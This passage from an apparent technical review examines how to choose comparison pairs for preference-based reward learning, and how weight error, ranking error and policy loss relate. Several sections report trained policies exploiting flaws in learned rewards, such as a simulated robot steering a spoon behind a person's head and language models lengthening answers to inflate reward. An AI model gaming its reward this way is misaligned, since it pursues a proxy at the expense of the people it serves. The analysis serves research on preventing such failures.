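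Shen's results support the D-optimal rule for small surveys, but the answers came from a reward model whose preferences never changed during the experiment. Keswani and colleagues found that adaptive rules lost their advantage over random pairs when the preferences of simulated people changed drastically. Mukherjee's simulation also suggests caution about updating too early, since a pilot of 100 answers for 36 weights made the largest prediction error much worse. Shen's smallest batch was 125 answers, so the experiments provide little evidence about updating after each of the first few dozen answers.

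### Experiments that could settle the disputes

To settle the dispute over gap size, researchers would need to vary the gap and the labels separately. They could choose narrow, medium and wide pairs by the absolute predicted gap before anyone labels them. Three sources would then label the same pairs: people, a reward model that always picks the higher-scoring response, and the same reward model choosing randomly with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The random choices should improve training on narrow pairs if those pairs train badly because the scorer is too consistent, and worsen it if the problem is wrong labels. Training both a reward model and a DPO policy on each of the nine sets would take 18 models, before any repeat runs. To test the explanation that the worst responses are unusual in kind, researchers could also compare equally wide pairs with and without the worst response.

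People should also judge the final models, on a mixture of close calls and clear choices. If each model were tested on different pairs, an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point difference in accuracy near 75% would require about 7,400 judgements per model (own calculation). Using the same test pairs for both models would usually reduce this number.

The dispute over fixed and adaptive lists could be cheaper to settle for reward models with named attributes. If 40 people judged each of 300 pairs, researchers could draw from the 12,000 recorded judgements to replay surveys of 50, 200 or 500 answers thousands of times. One group of surveys would use a D-optimal list calculated once from a prior. Another would use the same rule and the same 300 candidates but update the weights after every batch, so that only the updating differed. Random pairs and uncertainty sampling would provide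 further comparisons. The researchers could measure how much the trade-off rate varied between replays and how accurately each fit predicted judgements on held-out pairs. A replay cannot reproduce fatigue or changes of mind that depend on question order, so the best fixed and adaptive rules would still need a live trial with new participants.

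## Which result has to be robust: the weights, the ranking or the trained policy

The replay of recorded judgements would score each survey on how much the trade-off rate varies and on how well the fit predicts held-out choices. These two scores can conflict. Suppose one survey gives weights of (4, 2) for accuracy and brevity, and another gives (3, 3). On the dominance pair (1, 1), where the first answer is both more accurate and shorter, both fits give a reward gap of 6. On the pair (0.6, −1), where the first answer is somewhat more accurate but much longer, the gaps are 0.4 and −1.2, so the fits rank the two answers in opposite orders. The difference in weights therefore matters to someone who has to judge pairs like the second, but not to someone who only judges pairs like the first.

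Researchers disagree about which pairs to show partly because they are concerned with different results. The experiments that favour strongly contrasting pairs mostly measure whether a model ranks new answers correctly. The arguments for close calls are about the trade-off rate, and most of the 2025 experiments on gap size measure a trained policy.

### Weight error, ranking error and policy loss

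Weight error is the difference between the fitted weights ŵ and the true weights w. Ranking error is the share of new pairs that the fit puts in the wrong order. Policy loss is how much worse a system performs when trained on the fitted reward instead of the true reward.

A simple model connects the three. Suppose that the accuracy and brevity of a language model's answers follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix S. Training raises the average reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the original model, equal to β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The best policy under the fitted weights then shifts the average answer by Sŵ/β, and the policy loss is

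(ŵ − w)ᵀ S (ŵ − w) / 2β

The matrix S therefore determines which weight errors matter (own derivation). The next table shows the formula's results for true weights of (4, 2), with equal spread on both attributes (own calculations). The possible gain is the most true reward that training could add, after subtracting the penalty.

| Fitted weights | Correlation of accuracy and brevity among answers | Pairs in the right order | Share of the possible gain lost |
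|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0.9 | 98% | 0.6% |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| (3, 3) | −0.9 | 69% | 68% |
| (8, 4) | any | 100% | 100% |

The weight error is the same in the first three rows. It has little effect when accurate answers are also brief, because moving weight from one attribute to the other then changes few rewards, but it matters a lot when accuracy takes extra words, as it plausibly does for a language model that explains its reasoning.

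In the last row, the trade-off rate and the ranking are both perfect, yet training gains nothing because the policy moves twice as far as it should. This doubles the improvement in reward but quadruples the penalty. A developer could fix this by doubling β, but only after noticing that the weights are too large. Small samples and best-versus-worst pairs both tend to inflate the weights. Someone who needs only a ranking can ignore this inflation, even though it would spoil a policy.

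### When two attributes rise together

Suppose now that accuracy and brevity always rise together by equal amounts in the compared pairs, so every attribute difference is a multiple of (1, 1). The answers then determine only the sum of the weights. Weights of (4, 2), (3, 3) and (6, 0) fit equally well, and even a very small ridge penalty selects (3, 3), which has the smallest sum of squares. Testing on held-out pairs from the same source would not expose the error, but it can show up in training when the policy changes one attribute without the other. If the true weights are (4, 2) and the policy learns to gain one unit of brevity by giving up 0.6 units of accuracy, the fitted reward rises by 1.2 while the true reward falls by 0.4.

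Attributes are rarely this strongly correlated, and when the correlation is weaker, the damage depends on how the attributes vary in the policy's answers. If the attribute differences have a correlation of 0.95 and the reward gaps are small, the variance of the estimated difference between the weights is 39 times that of their sum. If the policy's answers keep the same correlation, the expected loss is the same as with uncorrelated attributes. It is about ten times as large if the two attributes vary independently in the policy's answers, and about 20 times as large if their correlation reverses to −0.95 (own calculations).

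In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured this kind of failure in simulated robots. They fitted neural reward models to 52,326 comparisons per task, labelled according to a known reward, then trained policies on the learned rewards.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
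|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a low signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth instead of a small distance. Both fall as the spoon approaches the mouth from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling behind the head, so the policy learned to bring the spoon towards the back of the head. The learned reward scored this policy higher than the policy trained on the true reward (277 against 124), which shows that the fault lay in the learned reward and not in the policy training. In the reaching task, performance improved greatly when the researchers removed the attributes that had no effect on the true reward.

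In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) call an attribute spurious if it predicts people's choices without affecting their preferences. They argue that a model can keep relying on such attributes even with unlimited comparisons from the same source. Correlation alone doesn't cause this. Enough comparisons would bring the spurious weight to zero if people followed the Bradley-Terry model with a reward linear in the other measured attributes, and if the attribute differences spanned the full space. The problem persists if the correlation is perfect or the choice model is wrong, for example because it lacks an attribute that people care about.

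Moya and colleagues study adding ties, which are pairs that match on everything people care about, differ only in the spurious attribute, and have a randomly chosen winner. A tie changes the fit only if the current model gives its two answers different rewards. They therefore select the ties with the largest difference, and they report similar reductions in spurious reliance with fewer ties than random selection needed. But someone has to decide which attributes are spurious. In the running example, people do care about brevity, so treating the pair (0, −1) as a tie would wrongly push the weight on brevity towards zero. It would be better to add ordinary comparisons that separate the attributes, such as (1, −1). Weights of (4, 2) predict that 88% of people will choose the accurate answer there, and weights of (3, 3) predict 50%.

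### Choosing pairs for the sake of the policy

The formula for policy loss also suggests a way to choose pairs. Let V be the average of d dᵀ over the compared pairs, as in the designs that ignore p(1 − p). After n comparisons, the covariance of the weight errors is roughly proportional to V⁻¹/n. Substituting this into the formula makes the expected policy loss proportional to

tr(S V⁻¹) / n

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With the identity matrix in place of S, this would be A-optimality. Including S removes the dependence on units, because stretching the brevity scale changes S and V⁻¹ in opposite ways.

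In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) prove that this quantity governs the loss of policies trained with DPO, even when the policy is not linear in the embedding. In the linear case, their version of S is the covariance of the embeddings among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Once n is large enough, the loss is at most a constant times tr(S V⁻¹)/n with high probability. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, averaged over a prior on the true parameters, for any method of fitting a policy to those comparisons. The two bounds match except for their constants, so a developer can use them to choose between designs, but not to work out how many comparisons to buy. Because the loss depends on the square of the weight error, halving it takes only twice as many comparisons.

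Under the resulting rule, the developer generates many answers per prompt, calculates the shares of comparisons that minimise tr(S V⁻¹), and draws the pairs to label according to those shares. The right S belongs to the best possible policy, which nobody knows in advance, so Han and colleagues use the original model's S. They justify this by pointing to the penalty that keeps the trained policy close to the original, and prove that the substitution worsens the criterion by at most a factor that depends on how far apart the two policies are. Like other designs that leave out p(1 − p), the rule can overrate dominance pairs when reward gaps are wide.

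Han and colleagues tested the rule in three settings:

- In synthetic data with known rewards, the rule did almost as well as one that used the true parameters. It needed fewer comparisons than uniform sampling. Sampling the answers that the original model writes most often did poorly and hardly improved with more data.
- On IMDb film reviews, they trained GPT-2-large on 175 comparisons, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. One test chose 175 of 1,000 prompts, and the other chose one of the 28 possible pairs among eight answers to each of 175 prompts. Over 30 and 80 repeat runs, the rule gave a better balance of reward and divergence than taking the first prompts or the first two answers.
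- On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, they selected 80,400 or 96,480 of 160,800 human-labelled pairs and trained Pythia-2.8B on them. GPT-4.1 compared the policy's answers with the preferred answers in the data. The rule beat taking the first pairs in the pool at both sizes and at all three levels of randomness in the policy's answers.

The last result comes from 500 test prompts per setting, so each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points (own calculation). The three levels of randomness also reuse the same trained policies. The IMDb result is more reliable because of the repeat runs. The experiments are good evidence that a calculated selection beats an arbitrary one. But neither language-model test included a D-optimal design or uncertainty sampling, so they don't show that weighting by S improves on D-optimality.

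An adaptive survey can also target a chosen result. The method in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer specify how to measure agreement between two rewards, for instance by whether they rank behaviours alike. It then selects the question expected to bring the remaining plausible weights into closest agreement on that measure. If only pairs like (1, 1) will matter, weights of (4, 2) and (3, 3) already agree, so a question about (1, −1) is unnecessary. A survey that selects questions by information gain would still include it, because the answer reduces uncertainty about the weights.

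This method outperformed information gain in three simulations where the questions came from one setting and the reward had to work in another. In one simulation, the questions compared Reddit comments about veterinary advice and the test used comments about philosophy. The rule that targeted choice probabilities eventually beat the rule that targeted rankings in that simulation, even on the ranking measure. Ellis and colleagues suspect this may be because the questions were chosen one at a time, without planning ahead. Aiming at the right result therefore helps, but the rule built for a particular measure does not always score best on it. All the answers were simulated, and about 95% of them agreed with the true reward.

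### Accurate reward models and good policies

Developers usually judge reward models by ranking accuracy, which can be a poor guide to policy loss. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight strong reward models with accuracies from 55.5% to 68.5% on its own test. Policies trained on them with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the least accurate reward model produced the best policy. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.37 between accuracy and policy quality on one benchmark. However, the accuracies there ranged only from 73% to 76%, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation.

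A reward model's accuracy predicts the trained policy's results better when the accuracy test resembles the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on a general multilingual test explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on the paper's own test of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. Results also depend on how easily a policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes, which *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes as more decisive than benchmark scores. In its experiments, a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model.

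Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, attribute over-optimisation mainly to uneven embedding lengths in the reward model. An over-optimised reward model keeps improving on data like its training set but stalls or gets worse on new prompts and on answers by unfamiliar language models. The reward w·φ is the product of the length of w, the length of the embedding φ and the cosine of the angle between them. Widening the reward gap between a chosen and a rejected answer always improves the Bradley-Terry fit to that pair. In their experiments, the length of w stayed close to 1, so the gaps grew through the embeddings, whose lengths became increasingly uneven.

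Their evidence is suggestive. A loss that pushes the gaps even wider made reward models less accurate in every test. But removing the effect of reward size did worst, so some of the variation in size must be useful.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

λ × (average reward of all answers in the training batch)²

Hong and colleagues describe the penalty as targeting extreme rewards. However, rewards of 100 and −100 average to zero and incur no penalty, and differentiating the formula shows that it pushes every reward in the batch equally (own calculation). The penalty must therefore work less directly than they suggest, although they did find that embedding lengths became more even.

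The penalty improved ranking only slightly. On new prompts with answers by unfamiliar models, the reward model that improved most went from ordering 79.4% of pairs correctly to 80.5% (converted here from the reported rank correlations). The effect on policies was clearer. Hong and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 model on the ordinary reward and on the penalised one, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward. ArmoRM's score stalled in the second half of training with the ordinary reward but kept rising with the penalised one.

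They then repeated the comparison with larger reward models, based on Llama-3.1-8B. RM-Bench tests reward models on pairs of responses of varying difficulty, and the two responses in a hard pair differ only subtly. AlpacaEval 2 measures the trained policy.

| | Ordinary fit | With the penalty (λ = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, all pairs | 70.1% | 70.2% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 47.8% | 52.1% |
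| RM-Bench, easy pairs | 88.4% | 85.0% |
| Policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 8.41% | 9.02% |
| Policy's average answer length | 2,180 | 1,337 |

The two reward models have almost the same overall accuracy, but their policies differ greatly in answer length. The win rate is 0.6 percentage points higher, which the paper's abstract describes as a 7% increase. That difference is smaller than its standard error of about one point on 805 questions (own calculation), so the shorter answers are the only clear improvement here. The ordinary reward model was a published one trained by other researchers, so differences in training may account for part of the contrast. The penalty improved accuracy on hard pairs but reduced it on easy ones. Hong and colleagues accept this because, in the RM-Bench paper, accuracy on hard pairs correlated best with policy quality, while accuracy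 on easy pairs hardly correlated with it at all.

### Choosing the target for a given use

The weights need to be stable when people will read them or when they justify a decision. A hospital that tells patients that years of life gained count twice as much as dependents needs that ratio to be correct, even if another ratio would put nearly all patients in the same order. Its survey has to vary the attributes separately, and it should publish an interval for the ratio. The same applies when researchers draw conclusions from a weight, as Taechoyotin and Acuna did about criticism in peer reviews. If the fitted ratio changes with the pairs shown because people decide differently about small and large differences, no single ratio is correct, and the hospital should report how the ratio varies.

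A stable ranking is enough for a reward model that filters harmful answers or picks the best of several drafts. The test pairs should then come from the answers it will have to rank, and each mistake should be weighted by the reward it loses. Ordinary accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but reversing the order of (0.55, −1) loses only the gap of 0.2, while reversing a dominance pair can lose 6.

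If a developer trains a policy on the reward, the answers that matter are the ones the policy will write after training. The original model may produce few of them, so a single round of comparisons can miss errors in the reward that the policy later exploits. Tien and colleagues recommend asking people for more comparisons during training, to separate attributes that matter from those that accompany them. In the running example, if training makes answers shorter and less accurate, the developer could ask people to compare them with the original model's answers. Those pairs would resemble (0.6, −1), which weights of (4, 2) and (3, 3) rank in opposite orders.
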